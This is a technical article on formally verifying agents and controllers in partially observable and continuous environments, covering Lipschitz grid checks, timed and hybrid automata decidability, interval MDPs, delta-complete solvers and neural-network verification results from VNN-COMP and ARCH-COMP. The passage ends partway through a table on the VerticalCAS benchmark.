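All these checks give the verifier more information than the agent has. The checker of the Tiger agent reads the tiger's position from the model, while the agent can only listen. Storm can analyse the theft version of Orchard as if the players saw everything, which gives the value 0.66574. Accessibility in the textbook sense describes only what the agent sees, so the verifier can still see the whole state of an inaccessible environment.

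A company that tests another company's agent may instead see the environment but not the agent's program or memory. It then has to allow for every policy, which brings back the undecidable threshold questions. The fully observable model still gives a safe upper bound on the probability of failure, though that bound may be too high to be useful.

After deployment, the verifier usually loses the access to hidden state that it had in simulation. In a simulation of the English tutor from Russell and Norvig's table, a variable can record whether the student has understood the lesson. With a real student, the tutor and its supervisors see only typed answers. Neither can directly check a rule such as "never move on before the student has understood", even if the supervisors proved that the tutor follows it in the simulation.

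A shield that runs alongside the agent with no better sensors has the same problem. It has to keep track of every state that the observations allow, and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. If a taxi hasn't checked its mirror, there could be a car in the next lane, so the shield must forbid the lane change until the taxi looks. This can make the agent very cautious. It can also take a lot of computation, because 30 states have about a billion subsets.

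Hidden states also make it harder to notice that the model is wrong. Suppose the Tiger agent's hearing is right only 70% of the time instead of 80%. The agent still opens a door when the difference reaches 3, and it still calculates a belief of 98.5% from the model, but its real chance of survival is 343/370, or about 92.7%. Someone who could see the tiger would soon notice that the agent was mishearing too often. Someone with only a record of the sounds could check how often the first two agree, which would be 58% of the time instead of the 68% the model predicts. That test works only if the errors are independent. If an echo makes the agent hear the same wrong side twice, the sounds may agree as often as the model predicts, and the fault will show up only when the agent opens the wrong door.

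## Can a continuous environment be reduced to a finite one?

A checker can often replace a continuous environment with a finite model, but rarely with an exact one. Exact models exist for a few simple kinds of environment, such as those where only clocks vary continuously. For most others, the finite model has to include everything that can happen in the real environment and some things that can't, so that a proof that the model is safe also applies to the real environment. Building such a model usually requires a limit on how fast the results change as the state or the action changes.

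### Pixels and grids

Russell and Norvig concede that a digital camera makes taxi driving discrete, so a checker could in principle go through every possible image. But the camera they describe delivers 25 images a second, each with a million 16-bit pixels. The number of possible images is $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, which has about 4.8 million digits and is far too large to check exhaustively. Describing the drive by quantities such as speed and location would take far fewer variables, but those variables are continuous.

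The obvious alternative is to put a grid over those quantities and check only the grid points. Suppose a robot arm has six joints, each with a motor that can turn either way at any power up to full. In steps of 1%, each motor has 201 settings, so the arm has $201^6$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$, joint actions per step. At a million checks per second, checking every action for one step from one state would take about two years. Halving the spacing would multiply the work by about 64.

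Even a grid that a computer can handle proves nothing about the values between its points, unless the checker knows something more.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s and is 50 m from an obstacle. Its agent picks an acceleration $a$, holds it for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops. In the first second the car travels $20 + a/2$ metres and reaches a speed of $20 + a$. Braking from that speed takes another $(20+a)^2/16$ metres. The distance left when the car stops is therefore

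$$m(a) = 30 - \frac{a}{2} - \frac{(20+a)^2}{16}.$$

A checker that tries only $a = -8$, $-4$ and $0$ finds margins of 25, 16 and 5 metres, and no danger. But an acceleration of 2 gives a margin of −1.25 metres, so the car hits the obstacle.

Now suppose the agent must keep its acceleration between −8 and 1. On this interval the slope of $m$ is at most 3.125 in size. The checker tests the ten whole numbers from −8 to 1 and finds that the smallest margin is 1.9375 m, at $a = 1$. Every other permitted acceleration is within 0.5 of a tested one, so their margins differ by at most $0.5 \times 3.125 = 1.5625$ m. Every margin is therefore at least 0.375 m, so the ten tests and the bound on the slope together prove that all of the infinitely many permitted accelerations are safe.

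The same argument works whenever the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If every action is within $r$ of a tested one, and the smallest tested margin is greater than $L \times r$, then every action is safe. A finite number of tests can therefore verify a continuous action set if the set is bounded, $L$ is known and the margin is large enough.

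The smaller the margin, the more tests it takes to prove safety. The car is safe up to an acceleration of about 1.61. Proving that it is safe at every acceleration up to 1.6 takes nearly 400 evenly spaced tests, because the margin at 1.6 is only 4 cm, and the number of tests grows without limit as the top of the range approaches 1.61. If the grid is too coarse, the check is inconclusive, which doesn't mean the car is in danger.

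Testing alone cannot supply $L$, because two tests give only a minimum for how fast the margin changes, and there could always be a narrow dip between them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a procedure for building finite models of unknown nonlinear systems from sampled data that assumes a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Some systems have no such constant. If a fault in the car's software disconnected the brakes at accelerations above 0.7, the margin would drop suddenly there, and the checker would have to treat the ranges on either side separately.

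Knowing how the margin varies with the action can make most of the tests unnecessary. More acceleration always leaves the car less room, so testing $a = 1$ alone would have been enough. Similarly, if the robot arm's margin is a concave function of the six motor settings, meaning that it never curves upwards, its lowest value is at a corner of the action range. The checker can then test 64 corners instead of $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ grid points.

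### When the reduction is exact

The car's agent made only one decision, but checking runs of any length also requires a finite model of the states. The best one comes from bisimulation, the kind of merging that Storm used to shrink Orchard. Either all the states in a merged group are bad or none are, and if one of them can move to another group in one step, the rest must be able to move to that group in one step too. A search over the groups then gives the same answer as a search over the states.

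A continuous environment can be reduced to finitely many groups of states if its only continuous quantities are clocks. In *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994), Alur and Dill studied machines with finitely many locations and several clocks that all run at the same speed. A step may require a clock to be above, below or equal to a fixed number, and it may reset clocks to zero.

A lamp has one button. The first press turns the lamp on dimly and starts a clock. If the next press comes less than a second later, the lamp becomes bright; otherwise it turns off. An agent can wait for any length of time before pressing, so it has infinitely many actions. But a press after 0.3 seconds has the same effect as a press after 0.7, so the checker needs only four groups of clock values: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, and above 1.

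With several clocks, the order in which they reach the next whole number also matters. If $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.7$, then $y$ will reach 1 first, as it will if $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.2$. Alur and Dill put two sets of clock readings in the same group, or region, if they have:

- the same whole-number parts,
- the same order of fractional parts, and
- the same clocks standing at exact whole numbers.

Once a clock passes the largest number the machine compares it with, its exact value no longer matters. In one example, the machine compares one clock with numbers up to 2 and another with numbers up to 1. This gives 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas.

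The checker can now run the ordinary search over pairs of a location and a region. Both "safe" and "unsafe" are exact answers, although the agent could choose any real number as its waiting time. The drawback is the number of regions. For $k$ clocks with largest constants $c_1, \dots, c_k$, Alur and Dill prove that there are at most

$$k! \cdot 2^k \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{k} (2c_i + 2),$$

which is about $10^{23}$ for ten clocks with constants of 10. Deciding whether a timed automaton has any acceptable run at all is PSPACE-complete.

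### Why one stopwatch is too many

Unlike clocks, most physical quantities don't change at a fixed rate. A hybrid automaton models such quantities with a finite set of modes and some continuous variables, which may follow a different law in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank. Depending on the position of a valve, the water level either falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3 cm per second.

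They found an algorithm that decides which states such automata can reach by translating them into timed automata. It works only if the automaton never compares two variables that follow different laws and always resets a variable when its law changes. The second condition excludes any ordinary water tank, because turning the valve changes the law for the water level without resetting the level.

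Without these conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state. Adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton, that is, a clock that the automaton can pause, is enough to make the problem undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by storing a counter of unlimited size in a clock that never goes above 4:

1. Every clock restarts from 0 when it reaches 4. A reference clock marks the laps, and the counter's clock runs ahead of it by $2^{1-u}$ seconds when the counter stands at $u$. A lead of 2 seconds means 0, a lead of 1 second means 1, half a second means 2, and so on.
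2. To subtract 1, the automaton has to double the lead, $x$. After the counter's clock restarts, the reference clock takes another $x$ seconds to do the same. The automaton runs the stopwatch during this gap, pauses it, and runs it again during the same gap in the next lap. The stopwatch then shows $2x$.
3. The automaton lets the stopwatch run on and restarts the counter's clock when the stopwatch reaches 4. This gives the counter's clock a lead of $2x$.
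4. To add 1, the automaton has to halve the lead. It guesses a new lead, doubles it by the same method, and checks that the result equals the old one. Runs with a wrong guess can't continue.

An automaton with two such counters can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the automaton reaches its final mode would therefore solve the halting problem.

The automaton has finitely many modes, and all its variables stay within fixed limits. The conditions that made the braking car checkable are therefore not enough for runs of unlimited length. Henzinger and colleagues note that the proof relies on the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent.

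No real device could work like this, because to store the number 100 the automaton has to detect a lead of about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ seconds, which the slightest disturbance would erase. The problem may therefore become easier if the checker can ignore very small differences.

### Which errors are acceptable?

Every approximate method changes the model, and the direction of the change determines which answers a verifier can trust:

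| Finite model | How it differs from the real system | Is "safe" reliable? | Is "unsafe" reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few sample actions | Leaves out actions | No | Yes |
| Cells with all possible successors | Adds runs | Yes | No, it may be a false alarm |
| Approximate bisimulation | Shifts states by up to $\varepsilon$ | Yes, if runs stay more than $\varepsilon$ from danger | Yes, if a run goes more than $\varepsilon$ into danger |
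| Interval MDP | Widens the probabilities | Yes, if it covers every action | No, it may be a false alarm |
| δ-decision | Loosens each condition by $\delta$ | Yes, within a time limit | Only for the loosened system |

The cell method divides the states into small boxes. For each box and each action, the checker finds every box the environment might reach next. Even if the environment is deterministic, the model is usually nondeterministic, because a box contains many states with different futures. Every real run has a counterpart in the model, but the model also contains runs that enter a box at one point and continue from another, which a real system can't do. If one of these runs leads to a bad state, the checker reports a false alarm, and the usual response is to try smaller boxes.

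Reducing actions to a finite set takes more care than reducing states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the standard construction, which divides the states and inputs into finitely many segments and replaces them with a finite set of abstract states and inputs. An engineer designing a controller can safely let a single sample action represent each segment, because the finished controller will use only the sample actions. A designer who restricts the braking car to −8, −4 and 0 gets a safe car. But if the claim is about every agent, an unknown agent may use the actions in between, so whatever is verified for each sample must be extended to its whole segment, for instance with a Lipschitz constant.

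### Errors that grow and errors that fade

An approximate bisimulation pairs each real state with a state of the finite model at most $\varepsilon$ away, and their next states also form a pair. Each real run therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ of a run of the finite model throughout. A checker can enlarge the bad region by $\varepsilon$ on every side and search the finite model. If no run of the model enters the enlarged region, the real system is safe.

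Whether such a model exists depends on whether small errors shrink or grow with each step. Suppose each step halves a quantity $x$, and the finite model rounds the result by up to 1 mm. The next step halves the old error before adding a new one, so the total error stays below 2 mm. If each step doubles $x$ instead, an initial error of 1 mm grows to more than a kilometre in 20 steps.

Engineers call a system incrementally stable if differences between its runs fade over time. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that every system with a strong form of this property has an approximately bisimilar model of any chosen precision. That model is finite if the system's states are bounded.

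Instability doesn't always rule out a finite model. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the doubling system on the range from 1 to 16. The paper divides the interval from 8 to 16 into four equal cells. Halving their endpoints gives four cells between 4 and 8, and halving twice more covers the rest of the range. Doubling maps each of the 16 cells exactly onto another until the run leaves the range, so the error never exceeds 1.

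An engineer may need more precision in some places than in others. Coppola and colleagues consider a requirement that allows an error of 0.5 near 1 and of 3 near 13. A model with the same precision everywhere would have to meet the strictest limit throughout, which would take 32 states. By merging cells where the requirement allows, they need only eight states. In their experiments on larger systems, such models were up to 50% smaller than those from a standard type of grid.

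These results apply to deterministic systems without inputs. A verifier could use them for a known deterministic agent by treating the agent and its environment as one system, but not to verify a claim about every agent.

When approximate bisimulation can't be achieved, approximate simulation may still be possible. Every real run must have a nearby counterpart in the model, but the model can have extra runs. *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) extends this approach to nonlinear systems that aren't incrementally stable. A "safe" answer is as reliable as before, with the same allowance for $\varepsilon$, but the extra runs can again cause false alarms.

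### Interval probabilities from continuous motion

If chance affects the motion, the checker also has to work out the probability of moving from one cell to another. This probability depends on where in the cell the system is, so the finite model gives a range. The result is an interval MDP, the kind of model that Volk and colleagues used for a die with an unknown bias. In *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Action-Spaces* (2022), Delimpaltadakis, Lahijanian and colleagues set the limits for moving from cell $q$ to cell $q'$ under action $a$ as follows:

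$$\check{P}(q,a,q') \le \inf_{x \in q} \Pr(\text{next state in } q' \mid x, a), \qquad \hat{P}(q,a,q') \ge \sup_{x \in q} \Pr(\text{next state in } q' \mid x, a).$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor tries to move forward by 1 m, but its wheels slip by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 m. The checker divides the corridor into cells 1 m long. From the start of the first cell, at 0 m, the robot ends up somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 m, so it reaches the second cell with probability 0.5. From the middle of the first cell it always reaches the second, and from the far end the probability is 0.5 again. The probability interval for reaching the second cell is therefore 0.5 to 1. The intervals for falling short and for overshooting into the third cell are both 0 to 0.5.

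To calculate the worst case, the checker lets an imaginary opponent pick any probabilities within the intervals at every step. The opponent can do at least as much harm as the robot's unknown position, so a guarantee for the interval MDP also holds for the real robot. But the opponent is too powerful, because it can give the robot a 25% chance of falling short and a 25% chance of overshooting in the same move. A real robot can fall short only from the first half of the cell and overshoot only from the second.

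*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) calls the standard construction general and sound, but criticises it for ignoring the system's structure. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) reduce the opponent's freedom by also setting probabilities for clusters of cells. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees than an ordinary interval MDP with the same division of states and disturbances.

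A better choice of actions can also narrow the intervals. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), an action of the finite model is a rule that turns the exact state into an input. The corridor robot could have the action "aim for 1.5 m", which means moving forward by $1.5 - x$ metres from position $x$. From anywhere in the first cell, the robot lands between 1 and 2 m, so the probability interval from 0.5 to 1 shrinks to exactly 1. The finite model has one action where the robot has a continuous range. This helps a designer, who can make the robot follow the rule, but not a verifier who has to allow for other agents.

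### Keeping the actions continuous

Delimpaltadakis and colleagues keep the actions continuous instead of sampling them. Their model has a finite number of states, and each transition probability lies in an interval whose limits are functions of the action. Each round of value iteration finds the action that gives the best result under the worst probabilities in these intervals. They show that this search splits into one maximisation problem for each possible next state.

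How hard these problems are depends on the shape of the functions. If the action set has flat sides and corners, some corner is always optimal when the limits are linear in the action, or when the lower limits are convex and the upper limits concave. An ordinary interval MDP with only the corners as actions then gives exactly the same answer as the continuous model. If the lower limits are concave and the upper limits convex, the best action may lie anywhere in the set, but standard convex optimisation methods can find it.

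They tested this last case on a randomly generated model with 25 states, three-dimensional actions and a horizon of ten steps, and compared it with models that use only a random sample of the actions:

| Actions in the model | Computing time (seconds) | Average shortfall from the optimal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 16.51% |
| 8 | 668 | 7.86% |
| 27 | 2,170 | 5.17% |
| 64 | 6,225 | 4.59% |
| 125 | 9,736 | 4.32% |
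| The whole continuous set | 2,212 | 0% |

The continuous calculation took about as long as the one with 27 sample actions. Using 125 samples instead of 27 took more than four times as long and closed less than a fifth of the remaining gap. The exact numbers mean little because they come from one small random model, but they show how slowly sampling can improve even in three dimensions.

For a designer, the shortfall only reduces performance, because the policy still earns at least the calculated reward. For a verifier who wants to know the most damage that any agent could do, leaving out actions makes the answer too low. The verifier also has to maximise the damage over both the agent's actions and the uncertain probabilities. In the case from the experiment, this problem is no longer convex, which can make it harder to solve than the designer's. Delimpaltadakis and colleagues suggest calculating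 an upper bound instead, which would still be a valid guarantee.

### Answers that are right up to δ

Another approach keeps the continuous variables and relaxes the question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, studied programs that determine whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. For the braking car, the question is whether there is an acceleration $a$ in the permitted range with $m(a) \le 0$. The program has to return one of two answers:

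- The formula has no solution.
- The formula has a solution if we loosen every condition by $\delta$, for example to $m(a) \le \delta$.

The first answer is exact. The second may be a false alarm, but only if the system comes within $\delta$ of failing. If both answers are true, the program may return either.

Suppose the car may use any acceleration from −8 to 1.6, and the smallest margin over this range is 4 cm. With $\delta$ at 1 cm, the program must report "no collision". With $\delta$ at 10 cm, "no collision" and "possible collision" are both true, so it may report either one. A "no collision" answer is therefore no evidence that the car has a 10 cm margin.

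No algorithm can decide such formulas exactly once they include the sine function, but Gao and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem is decidable for almost any function that a computer can approximate, as long as every variable has a bounded range. The relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Their proof generalizes the argument about the braking car. The algorithm works out how fast each function can change, chooses a grid fine enough that no function varies by more than $\delta/4$ around a grid point, and evaluates the formula at each point. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) covers formulas that mix "for every" and "there is", such as "for every disturbance there is a safe action".

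Gao, Kong and colleagues applied the idea to hybrid automata in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) and built a tool called dReach. One of their examples is a ball that bounces when its height is exactly zero. In the loosened model, it may bounce at any height within $\delta$ of zero, and its speed and position may also be slightly off. This model contains every run of the original and some extra ones, so if the loosened ball can't reach a bad state, neither can the original.

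The tool's "safe" answer applies only up to a chosen time and a chosen number of mode changes, because the problem is undecidable without these limits. Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a "δ-unsafe" system as unsafe, since real systems always face small disturbances. This is reasonable if $\delta$ is about as large as the disturbances the system will face. If $\delta$ is much larger, the tool could reject a good design.

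*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) needs neither $\delta$ nor the time limit. It restricts the language engineers use to write claims, so that a true claim stays true if the numbers change by a small enough amount. An engineer may claim that $x$ is greater than 0, but not that it equals 0. A controller may test whether a reading is within 0.1 of a target, but not whether it equals the target exactly, since that would mean checking infinitely many decimal places. The counter machine built from clocks depends on such exact tests.

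Abou El Wafa and Platzer show that if a hybrid system can reach some state, and the claim that it can is expressible in this language, then the claim has a proof, even if the run takes arbitrarily long. A program that searches through all possible proofs will therefore eventually confirm any collision that doesn't depend on a perfect coincidence. The result does not cover claims that the system will never reach a state, so if there is no collision, the search may never end.

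## What can be proved about neural-network controllers in continuous environments?

Verification tools can now settle most questions about what a small neural network does across a whole region of continuous inputs, often within seconds. Proving that the network keeps its environment safe over time is much harder. In the latest competition for that task, the controllers had at most a thousand neurons, and no tool proved safety from the full range of starting states for longer than 20 seconds.

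To verify a network alone, a tool checks whether every input in a given region produces an acceptable output. Verifying the closed loop also requires tracking how each output affects the environment, which then supplies the network's next input. A network can pass the first check and still fail in the closed loop. For example, it may always advise a pilot to turn when another aircraft is within a mile, but a turn at that distance may come too late.

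### Five advisories, infinitely many inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs include the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed the advisories in advance by solving a POMDP and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a rounded value of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together, the networks occupy less than 3 megabytes.

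Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test Reluplex, a new verification method. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the five remaining inputs vary continuously, so a network could still give a wrong advisory between the tested cases.

Each network gives every advisory a score, and the lowest score wins. Let $s_1$ be the score for "clear of conflict" and $s_2$ to $s_5$ the scores for the four turns. To prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, the tool searches that region for an input with

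$$s_1 \le s_2,\quad s_1 \le s_3,\quad s_1 \le s_4,\quad s_1 \le s_5.$$

The property holds if no input violates it. To prove that the network always advises "strong right" in a given region, the tool runs four searches, one for each other advisory, to check whether that advisory can score as low as "strong right" or lower.

When a tool checks the network alone, the size of the action set makes little difference. With a finite set of outputs, a property reduces to a few comparisons, and a claim about a continuous output, such as "the acceleration never exceeds 1", is a single comparison. Verification is difficult because these comparisons have to hold for infinitely many inputs.

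### How the check becomes finite

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes. A ReLU node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the node is "on") or 0 if it isn't (the node is "off"). If we fix which nodes are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm can check whether any input in the region satisfies the comparisons. Checking every on/off pattern would give an exact answer, unlike checking a grid of inputs, but there are $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many for any computer to go through. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any formula from 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network.

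The Reluplex tool avoids checking most of the cases. It gives each node two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. Once it has repaired the same node five times, it splits the problem into one case with the node on and another with it off. The search also narrows the range of values each node can take, and a node whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the nodes often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

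Some of the results from 2017 were:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | Holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Fails for 35 networks, holds for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Both hold for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
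| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Fails for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The two failures had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the original table on that input. The engineers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers decided this was acceptable, so the error was in the specification.

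Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

### The same properties in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition in neural-network verification, has been held annually since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

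The tool PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network for property 1, if the published run times follow the order of the properties, as the verdicts suggest. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it could solve. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, and the tool α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both ran on machines with graphics processors.

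The best current tools calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because the two nodes are never on together. If the tool splits the inputs into $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$, one node is off in each half, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof is complete. Real tools use tighter bounds, but they also alternate between bounding and splitting.

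### How much the network tools can settle

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Its share varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
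| Image classifier VGGNet16 | Up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Simplified object detector | Up to 8,112 | Not comparable | 72 | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

The table omits the object detector's parameter count because the published figure is a range, from 22,000 to 37 million, which can't be right for a single network.

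Whether a tool succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The largest network in the table was fully solved, but the smallest transformers were not. A small change to an image switches few ReLU nodes on or off, so even a huge network may need few splits. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 questions about networks trained to be easy to certify. Most of these questions were chosen because they had previously taken a long time.

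Verification tools are programs and have bugs of their own. A wrong answer costs 150 points in the competition, against 10 for a correct one. Eight of the 13 tools lost points this way:

| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers overstate the danger because they include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer traced many of its failures to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. False proofs are more serious and harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a claim that none exists takes a proof that another program can verify, and the competition doesn't yet require one.

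On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

### Following the closed loop

To check a controller together with its environment, most tools use reachability analysis:

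1. Enclose all possible starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Push this set through the network to get a set that contains every command it might give.
3. Push the states and commands through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every state the environment could reach before the next command.
4. If this set touches a bad state, stop and report a possible failure. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the time limit.

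Suppose a car is $x$ metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and there are barriers 3 metres from the centre on both sides. Each second, a network moves the car sideways by $u = -x/2$, so the next position is $x + u = x/2$. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it gets closer to the centre every second.

A tool that uses only intervals doesn't find this. From $x$ between −1 and 1, it calculates that $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore that $x + u$ is between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit combines $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, a command that the network gives only at $x = -1$. The same error occurs at every step:

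| Time | True distance from the centre | Intervals only | Intervals that keep the link between $x$ and $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 s | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 s | 0.125 m | 3.375 m | 0.3 m |

After three seconds, the enclosure crosses the barriers and the tool raises a false alarm. Splitting the starting interval into 20 equal pieces only delays the alarm until the eleventh second, because each piece still grows by half at every step.

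The last column shows a better remedy, in which the tool represents the command as $-x/2$ plus an error of at most 0.1. Half of $x$ then cancels when the tool adds the command to $x$, so the enclosure shrinks towards 0.2 metres and never reaches the barriers. Current tools do this with richer sets, such as zonotopes and Taylor models, which record how the variables depend on one another.

### Barrier certificates

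Reachability analysis normally stops at a time limit, since no algorithm can decide unlimited runs for every hybrid system. A barrier certificate can cover runs of any length without following them. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every bad state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ for every possible next state $x'$.

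A run that starts with $B \le 0$ can then never reach a bad state. For the car, $B(x) = |x| - 1$ works. If the car is within 1 metre of the centre, it will be within 0.6 metres a second later, even with the error of 0.1. This one-step check proves that the car never hits a barrier.

Finding $B$ is the hard part. Engineers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, and then have to verify that it meets the conditions throughout the state space. They can combine the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one large network, which reduces verifying the closed loop to verifying a single network.

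VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, confirming six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six. A counterexample shows only that the certificate is wrong, so the controller may still be safe.

Another benchmark concerned Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every run and so show that a system settles at its target. It contained 80 properties to check for a simplified drone's controller. α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck resolved all 80, while no other tool proved any. The drone's equations of motion were a small trained network, so the proofs apply to that approximation of a drone.

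### Results for closed loops

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. Some results were:

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it safe, in 3 to 66 seconds |
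| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | JuliaReach proved it for a smaller set of starting states |

There were 23 questions, counting each benchmark's variants separately, and the tools together fully settled all but the last two in the table. CORA's proof for the pole covers only 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the starting states. JuliaReach's proof for the docking spacecraft covers half the range of starting speeds in each of two directions, which is a quarter of the starting states. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking the starting range a hundredfold in each of six dimensions.

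CORA's simulated runs of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but its enclosure of the possible states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with the distance to the other spacecraft. They think the pole-balancing problem is hard because the controller acts 50 times a second, and each command can loosen the enclosure further.

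The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so they are far smaller than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

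The verification result can also depend on the model of time. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the same controller fails.

### Menus and continuous commands

In VerticalCAS, an ARCH benchmark, the controller chooses among nine advisories that tell a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. It uses one small network for each previous advisory. Every tool run on it finished each case in under 0.4 seconds. The fixed set of advisories only partly explains this speed, since the benchmark also has simple equations of motion and lasts just ten steps.

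If every state in the enclosure leads to the same advisory, the tool can determine the command exactly and the network adds no error. With a continuous command, the network usually adds some error at every step. But if states in the enclosure lead to two different advisories, the tool has to follow both, and the number of cases may double at each step. CROWN-Reach avoids this in VerticalCAS by checking that only one advisory is possible at each step.

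The pilot also has a choice, because most advisories allow three different accelerations. The specification requires safety for all of them, but the tools followed only one per step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | "Worst" acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
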